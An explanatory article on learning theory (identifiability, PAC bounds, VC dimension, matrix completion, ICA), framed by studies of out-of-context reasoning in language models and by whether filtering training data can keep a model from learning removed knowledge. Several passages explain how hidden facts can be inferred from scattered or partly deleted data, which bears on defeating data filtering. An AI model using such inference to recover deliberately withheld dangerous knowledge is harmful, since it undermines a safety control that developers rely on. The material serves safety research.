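# Which Hidden Structures Learners Can Provably Infer from Scattered Examples

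## What does it mean to infer something no single example states?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies when a procedure can work out a general rule from examples, and how much data and computation it needs. In many of the problems it covers, the examples together imply something that no single example states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a simple case for language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. They wrote about 5,000 short documents about a place they called "City 50337", each giving its distance or direction from one known city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. No document names or describes the place, and every known city in the documents is at least 2,000 km away, so no nearby city reveals the answer. But Paris is the only well-known city that fits all the distances.

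Developers can filter training data so that a model never reads a dangerous fact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used a classifier to label medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in a corpus and removed what was flagged. The data-censorship problem is whether a model can infer the removed knowledge from the remaining data. *DETER* (2026) reports that models can still learn a filtered subject even under sophisticated data selection.

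### Latent, documents and questions

The hidden fact, z, is called the latent. A process φ_T(z) produces training documents d₁, …, dₙ, and a second process φ_E(z) produces test questions. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a learner can answer them well only if it has inferred z from the documents. In the city case, z is the location of City 50337. The training process picks a known city and gives its distance from City 50337, with slight noise. The test questions are about what country City 50337 is in, or what people commonly eat there. In other tasks from Treutlein and colleagues, z is the bias of a coin, a function that divides by three and rounds down, or a string of hidden bits.

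A learner with perfect geometry but no knowledge of geography could use the distances to locate the city on a map, but could not name it as Paris. What a set of documents implies therefore depends on what the learner already knows, and a language model trained on much of the web has a great deal of knowledge.

The model has no access to the documents at test time. If it still answers correctly without first writing out intermediate steps (its chain of thought), researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text available to the model. The reasoning might happen in the computation that produces the answer, and some of it might also happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to encode its data.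 City 50337 is an example of inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers one latent from many documents.

In learning theory, a learner is any procedure that turns examples into a hypothesis or into predictions. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate answers assumed to contain the true latent. For City 50337, the class could be every point on the globe or a list of a few hundred large cities, and the list makes the problem far easier. Some restriction is unavoidable. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the no-free-lunch theorem: if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other.

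*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses poker to illustrate several ways a learner can receive data. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A learner given positive examples sees only pairs from that set. Labelled examples also include pairs outside it, and each pair is marked yes or no. A learner can also choose its own queries. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular pair is in the set. In an equivalence query, it proposes an entire rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. If it proposes that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, a pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample.

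Ordinary text consists mostly of positive examples, since people write sentences they accept and seldom list the ones they reject. The shortage of negative examples matters less for some latents than for others. Shafer (2021) points out in *Language Identification in the Limit* that a function can be treated as the set of its input–output pairs. The positive example "Sydney, 16,900 km" therefore rules out, noise aside, every other distance from Sydney, whereas a grammatical sentence does not rule out any other sentence.

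### Predicting, identifying and stating

A learner that has seen the distance documents might be able to predict the distance to a city that was not in them. It might be able to identify the latent, picking Paris from all the candidates. Or it might be able to state the latent in words and use it for something unrelated to distances. People tend to call all three "learning where the city is", and in this experiment they occurred together to a fair degree. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, missed distances to unseen far-off cities by 283 km on average, named the right city 56% of the time, and put 57% probability on the right food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

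A learner can also predict accurately without inferring the law behind its examples. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in unseen systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not include the distance between planet and sun. When the researchers gave a comparison learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time, so the search method did not cause the failure.

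*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that a learner can come to produce valid new sentences of a language in settings where no learner can identify that language.

It is more familiar for a learner to identify something without being able to state it. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, had in mind skills such as recognising a table, which people have clearly learned but find hard to put into words. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, could read the gravitational force off the internal activity of a network that output only planetary positions. In one of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, models reproduced the outputs of two unnamed functions almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than chance, at picking out which two functions they were. Asking a model what it has inferred is therefore a weak test, because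 a wrong answer may mean only that the model cannot put the latent into words.

### Where inference can fail

Suppose a café always sells a coffee and a cake together and prints one total. No pile of receipts, however high, will reveal the price of the cake. The latent here is not identifiable: unlimited data of the given kind would still leave more than one candidate. (Theorists often accept a latent as identifiable when the remaining candidates differ only by a stated symmetry, such as a swap of two labels.)

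By contrast, enough flips of a coin will reveal its bias to any precision, but five flips will not show whether it is slightly loaded. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence is called sample complexity, and it can be larger than intuition suggests. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that a learner needs at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time.

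Even when only one answer fits the examples, finding it can take an unreasonable amount of time. Valiant gave an example from cryptography. If a cipher withstands an attacker who can choose messages and see their encrypted forms, then no feasible procedure can learn the encryption function from such examples, although anyone with the key can compute it easily. So if such ciphers exist, there are simple functions that no practical learner can infer, even from enough data to determine them.

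Trained networks add another difficulty, because training may arrive at a different solution that fits the examples equally well. A commuter who has memorised the turns between home and office arrives as reliably as one who has learned the street map, but cannot work out a detour when a road closes. Liu and colleagues produced a clear example with simulated elliptical orbits. They varied how many past positions a transformer received as input and tested which physical quantities they could recover from its internal activity with a linear formula.

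| Past positions visible | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network saw only the current and previous positions, which are all Newton's law needs, it came to represent force. Given a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. The orbits were of the same kind in both cases, so neither missing information nor a shortage of data can explain the difference. The network with the long history made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for better prediction would therefore have favored it over the network that represented force.

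Given this, the negative result of Vafa and colleagues seems to come from their network's design more than from transformers in general. Their network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and Liu and colleagues found that the network had only partly reconstructed the map. However, the newer result comes from a simpler set-up, and its linear test can find only quantities that the researcher already thought to look for.

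The remedy depends on which difficulty a learner faces. Another thousand receipts of the same sort will not reveal the price of the cake, but a single receipt for a coffee alone will. This is a problem for anyone trying to hide a latent by deleting documents, because one overlooked document of a different type can help the learner more than thousands of the type already there.

### What counts as success, and what "provably" covers

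Most of the theorems use one of two standards. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", goes back to Valiant. In Angluin's formulation, some probability distribution D, unknown to the learner, generates the labelled examples, and the same D supplies the cases on which the learner's answer counts. Write L* for the target set and d(L, L*) for the probability that a case drawn from D belongs to one of L and L* but not to the other. The learner must stop and output a hypothesis L for which

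Pr[ d(L, L*) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of drawing examples that lead it to a rule that misjudges at most 1% of new cases. This guarantee must hold for every D. Valiant also required the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

PAC learning is thus a standard for prediction. A straight flush turns up about once in 65,000 poker hands, so a learner could always be wrong about straight flushes and still meet the standard. The standard amounts to identification only if every two candidates in the class disagree on more than a share ε of the cases and the learner must answer with a candidate. Under those conditions, the true candidate is the only answer within ε of the truth.

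In identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s, a learner must find the exact answer but has no deadline. Shafer explains it as a guessing game. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and reveals 6, then 18, then 60, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6. The teacher then reveals 14, so the learner changes its guess to the even numbers. The next number, 1002, fits that guess, so the learner keeps it. The teacher may use any order but must eventually reveal every member of the set, and never says whether a guess is right. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on the right set for good, even if it doesn't know that it has.

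Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a small example showing that this doesn't guarantee success after any fixed amount of data. Suppose there are two candidates, the set of all strings of letters and the set of strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even length" until it sees a string of odd length will eventually be right in either case. But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough, because the teacher can always hold back the first odd-length string for longer.

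A proof that a latent is learnable assumes that the latent comes from a stated hypothesis class and the data from a stated source, and shows that the learner meets a stated standard. Nobody can write down the class or the source exactly for a language model trained on web text, so the theorems suggest what could happen there but don't guarantee it. Small changes in the terms can reverse the conclusion. Angluin considers a hidden set that contains a single string of n zeros and ones. A learner that must be exactly right, and may ask only whether a guess is correct, needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, because each wrong guess rules out only itself. For n = 20, that is more than a million. If the learner may instead propose a set and receive any member of the hidden set that its proposal leaves out, one query is enough. Under the PAC standard, the number of random labelled examples the learner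 needs grows only in proportion to n. That many are enough because a hidden string that hasn't appeared in the sample is very probably so rare that the learner can name any other unseen string and still be approximately correct. The learner can therefore meet the PAC standard without discovering the hidden string.

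## When do the examples determine the hidden structure at all?

Identifiability has an exact definition. Write P_z for the probability distribution of the documents when the latent is z. Identifiability means that, for any two candidates z and z′,

P_z = P_z′ implies z = z′.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with two coins. The first is a real coin that lands heads with probability θ, and unlimited flips determine θ. The second is a computer simulation that draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. Its chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. Even unlimited flips therefore determine only this ratio,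 not μ and σ separately, but the ratio is enough to predict the next flip.

Because the definition compares whole distributions, a better algorithm can't help a learner whose latent fails the test. (When a learner sees sentences in an arbitrary order there is no distribution to compare, and tell-tale sets, finite sets of sentences from a language that no smaller candidate language contains in full, do a similar job.)

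### Distances to a hidden city

Suppose the distances to City 50337 are exact and the learner knows where the reference cities are. The distance from Sydney, 16,900 km, leaves a circle of candidates. Its centre is the point opposite Sydney, in the Atlantic, and its radius is about 3,100 km. Paris is close to this circle, and so is London, because their distances from Sydney differ by less than 40 km. The distance from New York, 5,840 km, gives a second circle, which crosses the first at Paris and at a point in the open ocean at about 6° north and 29° west. The distance from Tokyo distinguishes them, because Tokyo is 9,700 km from Paris and about 15,200 km from the point in the ocean.

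A little algebra shows when this works. Describe each place by an arrow of length one from the centre of the Earth. If x is the arrow to the hidden city, aᵢ the arrow to a reference city, dᵢ the distance between them and R the Earth's radius, then

aᵢ · x = cos(dᵢ / R).

Each distance is thus one linear equation in the three coordinates of x. Two equations and the fact that x has length one leave two solutions, which are mirror images across the plane through the two reference cities and the Earth's centre. A third city rules out the mirror image unless it lies in that plane. If every reference city were on the equator, even a thousand of them would not distinguish a place 40° north from the place 40° south on the same meridian.

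The distances in *Connecting the Dots* are noisy. If the errors average out to zero, the noise doesn't affect identifiability, but the learner needs more documents.

A learner that knows City 50337 is a city could have stopped after two distances, because the other candidate is under water. It also needs to know where Sydney and New York are. Suppose instead that it received the distance between every pair of cities, but with code numbers in place of all the names. It could reconstruct the shape of the map, but it couldn't distinguish the globe from a rotated or mirror-image copy, because all the distances would be the same. *Determining Generic Point Configurations From Unlabeled Path or Loop Lengths* (2017) proves a similar result for points in flat space, with even less information. If the points are in general position and the measured distances are enough to place them one after another,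 the list of lengths determines the configuration up to such symmetries, even without a record of which pair each length belongs to. The points' names still can't be recovered.

### Filling in a table

In a table of the cosines of the distances between cities, each row and each column can be given three numbers. Multiplying the row's numbers by the column's in pairs and adding the products gives the entry where they meet. The rank of a table is the smallest number of pairs that will produce every entry this way, so this table has rank three or less.

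Rank one is the easiest case, with Mᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ. Suppose a print shop multiplies a rate for the paper by a factor for the size. A small matte poster costs 2 euros, a large matte one 6 and a small glossy one 3. A large glossy poster must then cost 9, because

M₂₂ = M₂₁ × M₁₂ / M₁₁,

provided that M₁₁ isn't zero. Nobody can recover the shop's rates from its prices, since doubling every paper rate and halving every size factor changes nothing. But the missing price is fully determined. A learner can therefore pin down one consequence of a latent without pinning down the latent, and often that consequence is what someone wanted to hide.

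In larger tables a learner can chain such steps. Draw a dot for each row and a dot for each column, and join a row to a column whenever the entry where they meet is visible. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) gives the exact condition: a rank-one table without zeros has a unique completion if and only if this graph is connected. The smallest patterns that work are trees, as *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) shows, so a table with m rows and n columns needs only m + n − 1 entries. They have to be in the right places, though:

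```
seven entries, enough      eight entries, not enough
■ ■ ■ ■                    ■ ■ · ·
■ · · ·                    ■ ■ · ·
■ · · ·                    · · ■ ■
■ · · ·                    · · ■ ■
```

In the pattern on the right, multiplying the numbers for the top two rows by any c and dividing the numbers for the left two columns by the same c changes every hidden entry but no visible one. An entry deleted from a rank-one table without zeros can still be recovered if another path joins its row to its column. For higher ranks the condition is more complicated, but Király, Theran and Tomioka prove in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) that, for almost all tables of a given rank, whether a particular missing entry is recoverable depends only on the positions of the visible entries.

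Usually nobody chooses the positions of the visible entries. For example, people rate the films they happen to have watched, and a company wants to fill in the rest. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that the missing entries of most low-rank tables can be filled in if the visible ones are in random places. Their theorem for an n × n table of rank r has three conditions.

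1. The rank is low. Such a table has only (2n − r)r free numbers, against n² entries. Below that many visible entries, infinitely many tables of rank r or less can fit, as Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, point out.
2. The table's content is spread out. If a table has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, a learner that sees a random 90% of it will see nothing but zeros one time in ten. Candès and Recht measure this by a number μ, the coherence, which runs from 1, when the rows and columns all carry equal weight, up to n/r.
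3. There are enough visible entries, and their positions are uniformly random. For ranks up to n^0.2/μ, it is enough to have

m ≥ C · μ · n^1.2 · r · β · log n.

Here C is a fixed constant and β is any number above 2. The chance of failure is then at most a constant times n^−β. In all other cases a particular procedure recovers every entry without error. It doesn't search for the table of lowest rank directly, since no known algorithm does that in a practical time for tables of any size. It minimises the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the strengths of the table's components, and standard software can do this. (Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, also tends towards low-rank solutions in some settings.)

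Recovery takes more entries when they are placed at random. A 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank one needs 1,999 well-placed entries, but it takes about 7,500 random draws on average just to hit every row at least once. Candès and Tao show that no method can succeed with fewer than the order of nr log n random entries. Recht's *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) proves a sufficient number within a constant and one logarithmic factor of that limit and, unusually, gives explicit constants, though they are large. For a perfectly spread-out table of rank one and β = 2, the bound requires about 2.7% of the entries when the table has a million rows and a million columns. For the 1,000 × 1,000 table, it requires over seven million entries, more than the one million the table contains. The procedure may still work well on small tables, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

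The assumption of random positions matters more for filtering. Deleting every document about a topic is closer to removing a whole row than to removing a random sample, and no method can recover a row with no visible entries. But if a rank-one table has no zeros and all its other rows are visible, one visible entry in the incomplete row is enough to recover the rest of it.

### Mixtures and hidden classes

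Suppose a drawer holds two types of coin, each with its own bias, in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly takes out a coin, flips it once, records the result and puts it back. These results can only determine the overall share of heads. A drawer of fair coins would give the same data as one where half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Flipping each coin twice before putting it back adds a second number, the share of double heads, but two numbers are too few to determine the three unknowns, which are the two biases and the proportion. Three flips of each coin give three equations, and these have a single solution, except that the data can't determine which type to call A and which B.

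The three flips have to stay together, because the two types would be unrecoverable again if someone cut the record into single flips and shuffled them. Scattered documents about a hidden thing therefore need some link between them. In the coin task of *Connecting the Dots*, the link is the coin's name, which appears in every document about that coin.

Joseph Kruskal proved the general theorem in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, showed how far it reaches. Each individual belongs to one of r hidden classes, and the learner observes three features that are independent of one another within each class. For each feature, write a table with one row per class that lists how probable each value of the feature is in that class. Let I be the largest number such that any I rows of the table are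 linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the three tables satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the data determine every probability and every class size, up to a relabelling of the classes. With two classes and three yes/no features, each I is 2 unless the classes agree on that feature, and 6 ≥ 6. Two features are never enough, for much the same reason that nobody can recover the print shop's rates from its prices.

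Allman and colleagues bundle many features into three groups to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no features are enough for r hidden classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a thousand classes, 21 features are enough. They apply the same method to hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each state emits a symbol. With ten hidden states and ten symbols, the distribution of three consecutive symbols determines the whole model.

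These last results hold generically, which means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. If two classes have identical probabilities, for instance, the data determine only their combined size. The theorems also assume that the learner knows the number of classes. Having fewer unknowns than equations doesn't guarantee that the data determine the parameters. A model with three classes and four yes/no features has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each free number in the distribution of the data. But the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit each typical one.

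### Independent components and the direction of cause

Two microphones record two people talking at once, and each picks up its own weighted sum of the two voices. The equation is x = As, where s holds the voices, A the weights and x the recordings. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for estimating A and s from x alone, assuming only that the voices are independent.

Recovery fails if both voices follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Many pairs of independent Gaussian values with equal variance, plotted as points, form a round cloud. Their density depends only on distance from the centre, so the cloud looks the same after any rotation and the data don't determine the rotation. But pairs of independent values spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a rotated square is easy to tell from an upright one. For non-Gaussian components, the data determine A up to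 the components' order, sign and scale. One way to find the components uses the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings are the original voices.

The shape of the variables' distributions can also determine whether the direction of causation is identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues compare two linear models with independent noise, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁. The direction is identifiable if the variables are non-Gaussian, but if they are Gaussian and have the same scale, the two models fit the data equally well and have the same coefficient.

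Without assumptions of this type about the shape of the noise or the form of the relationships, passive observation reveals a causal graph at best up to Markov equivalence. Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences. Suppose that rain makes the street wet and a wet street makes cyclists slow down. Rain and speed are then related, but not among days on which the street is equally wet. The reversed chain, from speed to street to rain, implies the same pattern, and so does a graph in which the wet street causes both rain and speed. A graph in which rain and speed both cause the wet street implies a different pattern, because rain and speed are then unrelated overall. People can tell that the first graph is right because they already know about rain.

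### Hidden factors without restrictions

In the microphone example, the recordings are weighted sums, but the hidden factors in a photograph (the object, its position, the light) combine in far more complicated ways. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, the examples don't determine the hidden factors, because there are always infinitely many solutions.

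Independence alone does not determine the hidden factors behind the data. Height and weight, for example, are related, but suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is independent of height, and the two together give back the weight, so they are two independent factors that explain the data perfectly. Keeping weight and replacing height with its percentile among people of the same weight gives a different pair that explains the data equally well.

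*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows what this means for neural networks. A representation is disentangled if changing one hidden factor changes only one component. The paper proves that any set of two or more independent continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to stretch each factor separately into a standard Gaussian, rotate the factors together, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and then undo the stretching. A learner that sees only the images cannot tell the original factors from the scrambled ones.

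They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. The theorem alone wouldn't have settled this, since it covers arbitrary data and real images might have had enough structure to favour the right answer. The images in these data sets apparently didn't have enough for these methods. The experiments are from 2018 and used small networks, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the theorem doesn't depend on network size.

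### What restores identifiability

If the learner can watch the same mixture under different conditions, much of the ambiguity goes away. Return to the two Gaussian voices, and suppose that one person speaks louder in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the recordings in the two periods, and D₁ and D₂ the diagonal matrices that hold the loudness of each voice. The weights A don't change, so

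Σ₁ = A D₁ Aᵀ and Σ₂ = A D₂ Aᵀ, which gives Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The learner can compute the left-hand side from the data, and its eigenvectors are the columns of A. These are unique up to order and scale as long as the two voices changed in different proportions. In that case the two clouds have different shapes, so a rotation that leaves the round one unchanged will change the other.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extended this idea to any smooth, reversible mixing function. The learner sees an auxiliary variable u, such as the time, alongside each observation x. The hidden factors must be independent given u, and their distributions must vary richly enough with u. The method trains a classifier to tell true pairs of x and u from pairs with shuffled u's, and the classifier can succeed only by learning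 how the factors depend on u. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) works out the case where u is a second view of the same thing. The learner then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate distortion of each one.

That is much better than an unlimited choice of scramblings, but the original guarantees for this method hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot tell from them how large a sample to collect. Ordinary text comes with a lot of auxiliary information, including dates, authors and translations. It is hard to say whether this information varies in the way the theorems require, because nobody can list the hidden factors behind a web corpus.

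For causal questions, the most direct remedy is an intervention. Hosing down the street on a dry day slows the cyclists but doesn't bring rain, which settles a question that observation alone could not. Such experiments can help even if the learner isn't told what the experimenter changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies this case. A corpus may well contain reports of interventions, such as trial results or repair logs, which can serve the same purpose as the café's receipt for a coffee alone.

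### Vectors inside language models

Identifiability theory also applies to the internal representations of language models. A model such as GPT-3 turns the text so far into a vector f and has a vector g for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The inner product f · g is the token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. The scores again form a low-rank table, with texts as rows and tokens as columns. The same ambiguity remains, because we can apply any invertible linear map to all the f's and undo it in the g's without changing any prediction.

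*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a proof that, under an assumption about the models' vectors, this is the only ambiguity. If two models of this form assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, an invertible linear map turns the representations of one into those of the other. So if a linear formula recovers some property from one model's vectors, a linear formula also recovers it from the other's. But the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because the linear map can mix them.

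However, two trained models never agree exactly, and the same work shows that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. It constructs pairs of models whose predicted distributions are very close in KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), although their representations are highly dissimilar and no linear map relates them.

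## How many examples does it take to learn a hidden function?

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a wrong candidate can also fit the data because the sample happens to contain no example that contradicts it. Calculating how unlikely this is gives the basic bound on sample complexity.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose a finite hypothesis class H contains the hidden function f. Each example is an input x, drawn independently from a distribution D, with its correct value f(x). The learner may output any consistent hypothesis, meaning any member of H that agrees with every example. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives in four steps how many examples the learner needs.

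1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the cases that D supplies. A single random example agrees with a given bad hypothesis with probability below 1 − ε.
2. Since the examples are independent, all m of them agree with that hypothesis with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| e^(−εm).
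4. This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad hypothesis gets at least one example wrong. The learner can then choose any hypothesis that fits all the examples.

There are 2,001² = 4,004,001 functions of the form f(x) = ax + b where a and b are whole numbers from −1000 to 1000, and the natural logarithm of that count is about 15.2. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (15.2 + 4.6)/0.05, or 397 examples after rounding up. A function that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 1.4 in a billion chance of fitting 397 random examples, so the chance that any of four million such functions fits them all is less than 1%.

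The size of the class has little effect on the bound. If a and b can each run from minus a million to a million, there are a million times as many candidates, but the bound only rises to 673. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify a candidate. At ε = 0.05, each bit adds about 14 examples to the bound. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest taking H to be everything that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can compute. About 14 billion examples would be enough for that class, although finding a consistent program could be computationally infeasible.

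### Why two points are enough for a line

Two exact points determine a and b in f(x) = ax + b. If f(2) = 11 and f(5) = 26, then a = (26 − 11)/(5 − 2) = 5 and b = 1. A learner that can choose x needs only one point. If f(10,000) = 70,003, then a = 7 and b = 3, because b is too small to make up for a different a. The bound of 397 examples is far higher than the number needed in either case.

Some of the gap arises because the proof uses only the size of H. Two different lines agree at no more than one value of x, so once the sample contains two different x's, only the true function fits it. The learner can therefore fail only if every example has the same x. In the worst case, one x appears just under 95% of the time, and 0.95^m drops below 1% at m = 90. So 90 examples are enough for this class, whatever D is.

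The rest of the gap comes from the demand that the guarantee hold for every D. Suppose x is 0 in slightly less than 95% of the examples and 1 in the others. Until a 1 turns up, the learner knows b exactly and has 2,001 equally good values for a. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, use a two-point distribution of this kind to prove that, trivial cases aside, every class of yes-or-no functions needs at least

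((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ)

examples, which is about 88 here. If x is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, two random examples have different x's 99.9% of the time, and two are enough.

Whether the examples are independent also matters. Four hundred copies of one article about a function count as one example, and text on the web contains many copies.

### No free lunch

Both calculations assume that f comes from a known class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, without such an assumption, no learner works for every yes-or-no function. If m is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a function f and a distribution D such that, after seeing m correctly labelled examples drawn from D, the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of outputting a hypothesis that is wrong on at least 1/8 of cases.

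To see why, take 2m inputs, let D be uniform over them, and consider all 2^(2m) ways to label them. The learner sees at most half of the inputs. For any unseen input, half of the labellings that fit the learner's data label it yes and half label it no. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which make up at least half of the total. Its average error is then at least 1/4, so for some labelling its expected error is at least 1/4. For that labelling, the error must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

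Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow 1,048,576 different profiles. If any rule might decide who gets a loan, then half a million decided cases give no information about the profiles that aren't among them. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that learning is hopeless in practice, because where one learner fails, another that starts with a small class of rules containing the correct one would succeed on the same task.

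### VC dimension

Counting candidates doesn't work for infinite classes, though many of these are easy to learn. Suppose a loaf comes out well if the oven's temperature is within some interval, and the learner must infer the interval from a record of past loaves. There are infinitely many intervals, but they can split any 100 distinct temperatures into good and bad in only 5,051 of the 2^100 possible ways. On any finite sample, the infinite class therefore behaves like a fairly small finite one.

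The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, suppose each function in a class labels temperatures inside some interval yes and all others no. This class shatters the pair 180° and 220°, because an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. It can't shatter any three temperatures, because an interval that contains the lowest and the highest must also contain the one in between. So its VC dimension is 2.

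Blumer and colleagues, building on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, prove that a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite (given a mild technical condition, and leaving running time aside). Necessity follows from the no-free-lunch argument. If the class shatters 2m points, then within those points every labelling is possible, and m examples reveal nothing about the rest. For sufficiency, they show that with VC dimension d any consistent hypothesis from the class will do after

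max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For the oven, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 2,568. A direct argument about intervals brings it down to 212, since the learner goes wrong only if it misses the good temperatures near one end of the interval or the other.

It took decades to settle how far the general formula can be improved. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) proved that any learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found a learner that achieves this bound, but it was complicated. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a very simple learner is also optimal. It divides the examples into three equal blocks, finds any consistent hypothesis for each block, and predicts by majority vote of the three. "Optimal"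 here ignores constant factors, and the constant in the theorem is ten million, which would mean over a billion examples for the oven.

The theorem is about yes-or-no functions. For functions with many possible outputs, such as ax + b, a related quantity, the DS dimension, replaces the VC dimension in the optimal rate (*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

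*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer whose attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions. With W parameters, L layers and inputs of length T, its VC dimension can reach the order of L·W·log(TW). For a billion parameters and 50 layers, L·W alone is 50 billion, so a sample-size guarantee based on VC dimension is useless for a model that reads 5,000 documents about City 50337. Such a model can still succeed, so the reason must be something that VC dimension doesn't measure, such as what the model already knew and which solutions training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

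### Occam bounds

Convex polygons have infinite VC dimension. For any number of points on a circle, and any choice of which to label "yes", the polygon whose corners are the "yes" points leaves out all the others. By the theorem, no fixed number of examples is enough to learn every convex polygon. But convex polygons with at most s sides have VC dimension 2s + 1. A learner that outputs the consistent polygon with the fewest sides never uses more sides than the true polygon has, so the number of examples it needs depends on the true polygon's number of sides rather than on the VC dimension of the whole class.

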